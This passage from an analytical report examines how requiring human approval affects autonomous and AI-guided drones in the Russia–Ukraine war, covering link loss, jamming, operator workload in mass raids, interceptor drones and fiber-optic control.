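In March 2025, Bondar said that "killer robots" had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concluded that Russia had probably fielded one, the V2U, whose onboard computer searches for and selects targets. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other way to contact an operator.

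In the paper's main case, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. This may have been the kind of false engagement that approval is supposed to prevent. But V2Us recovered that June and July still carried mobile-network modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

Russia has since removed the link from a cheaper drone too. The ordinary Molniya, a plywood aircraft that Russia launches in large numbers, needs an operator to lock the target before it can finish an attack. In July 2026 Ukraine announced that it had shot down a version with no control antenna, which searches for targets and attacks by itself (Euromaidan Press, *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected*, 2026). Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on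 December 2. It adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but it does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so.

The V2U and the new Molniya take off without a link, so losing one is not why they choose their own targets. The Hornet is closer to a weapon that does so because it has lost its link. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (2026), an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, which uses Hornets against supply trucks far behind the front, said the software can recognize and attack a target without the operator. He said the corps leaves the decision to a person because "we do not want to over rely on the artificial intelligence". Outsiders can't check what happens when the link fails.

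The operator may have to decide quickly. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the Hornet's cameras pick up targets at an average of 300 to 500 meters. At its reported attack speed of 200 km/h, the Hornet covers that distance in 5 to 9 seconds, so the five-second minimum that ARI proposes would take most of that time. Azov sometimes has one drone watch the target while another attacks, which could give the operator more time to view it.

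Neither side has published a hit rate for attacks in which the weapon chose the target, or a count of the wrong targets it hit. UN experts reported that a Turkish-made drone may have hunted fighters on its own in Libya in 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* There was no measured result in that case either.

The break-even rule can still show when removing approval would be justified. Suppose a drone loses its link in 31% of attacks, the share that Jajcay's team lost to enemy jamming, and holds fire when it cannot ask for approval. When the link works, the operator stops half of the wrong attacks and never refuses a right one. Requiring approval then prevents about 65% of wrong attacks and loses 31% of right ones. If attacking a wrong target and missing a right one are equally bad, and the drone always hits, approval is worthwhile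 as long as fewer than about 68% of the software's choices are real military targets. If hitting a civilian vehicle is ten times as bad as missing a truck, that threshold rises to about 95%.

An attacker can usually tolerate more misses than a defender. If a Hornet without a link doesn't attack a truck, the unit can send another $6,000 drone the next day, but a ship that fails to stop a missile may not get another chance.

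### How many targets one operator can approve

Even with a perfect link, an operator can have too many targets to consider. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that since the summer of 2025, Russia has launched raids of more than 400 Shahed-type attack drones four or five times in most months, partly to exhaust Ukraine's defenses. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's drone strikes triple in effectiveness, Ukrainian officials warn* reports that one attack in July 2025 included 728 drones and decoys.

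Such a raid spreads across many places, so the important number is how many drones reach one defended site at once. If 100 arrive together at 100 knots and the defenders can engage them over the last 10 km, the defenders have about 200 seconds to do so.

| Time per approval | Approvals per minute | Targets one operator can approve in 200 seconds | Operators needed for 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
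| 5 seconds | 12 | 40 | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 10 | 10 |

At this speed, about five people could therefore make the 100 individual engagement decisions General Murray asked about. They would need to divide up the targets so that no two people approve the same drone. Jet-powered drones flying twice as fast would require twice as many operators, and a sea-skimming missile would leave operators almost no time to approve an engagement.

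Approving drones in groups changes the limit much more than approving them faster. If an operator takes 20 seconds to approve a group of ten, one person can cover all 100 in the 200 seconds, but with only two seconds per drone. If 2% of the tracks are friendly aircraft, about 18% of the groups will contain at least one, and the operator will approve a shot at it unless they notice it. Group approval is safer when the members share something that friendly aircraft don't, such as having crossed the front line together on the same course. Approving such a group closely resembles the advance approval that Aegis crews give.

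#### Interceptor drones

In large drone attacks, the number of available pilots may limit the defense more than approval does. Ukraine increasingly shoots down drones with other drones, such as the Sting, a small interceptor that can take off from any flat surface. The Sting brought down a jet-powered version of the Shahed for the first time on November 30, 2025, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. If each chase keeps one pilot busy for five minutes, stopping 100 drones at once takes 100 pilots, and a 10-second approval adds only about 3% to each pilot's work.

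If software flew the whole chase, five people could approve the same 100 interceptions, and approval would become the limit on how many were possible. Automating the steering therefore brings a large gain while people still approve every shot, but it then strengthens the argument for removing approval.

The published results don't show how close Ukraine is to that point. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports the overall kill rate for jet-powered drones, and Euromaidan Press credits one company's interceptors with 43% of the Molniyas that Ukraine brought down in March 2026. Neither figure separates drones that escaped because nobody was free to approve a shot from those that escaped because no interceptor was near or the interceptor missed.

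Public accounts of the defense against Iranian missiles and drones in 2026 are no more helpful, because they do not establish whether crews approved shots one by one or let automatic modes fire. More is known about the American strikes on Iran. ARI writes that AI helped produce targets faster than people alone could sustain, that targeting errors followed, and that it was unclear whether analysts could properly check the recommendations. An attacker who overloads its own approvers this way can often slow its strikes, but a defender can't slow down an incoming raid.

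### Reducing the cost of approval

Requiring human approval reduces a weapon's effectiveness most when the weapon has no communication link at the moment it must choose a target, or when more targets arrive at once than people can consider. Engineers and commanders can make both situations less common.

Locking on from a kilometer away is enough to beat a jammer that protects only the few hundred meters around a tank, because the pilot approves the target before the link drops. To counter jamming that covers a whole area, many units have turned to drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. The share of these drones among those used by Ukraine's National Guard rose from about 20% to 70%, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. With the cable, a person still steers and approves until impact, so its rapid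 spread is further evidence that the radio link was a bigger problem than human control. Jajcay notes that the cable can snag, that the drone can't easily circle, and that a model with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one.

Over longer distances, Azov's crews connect through Starlink satellites and other systems that they keep secret. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine also uses AI before launch to plan routes around known jammers. These links may not stay reliable, since the Azov officer said that a set of frequencies can work one month and fail the next. But he guessed that jamming is only about 10% of the effort to stop drones. Other defenses, such as nets, shotguns and interceptors, stop a drone whether or not a person approved its target.

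Against large raids, the simplest remedy is to add approvers. Ukraine has spread air defense so widely that its largest private delivery company now shoots down Shaheds, as Kryzhanivska reported in October 2026. More crews can consider more targets, but each new crew needs to know where friendly aircraft are. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was isolated and lacked that information.
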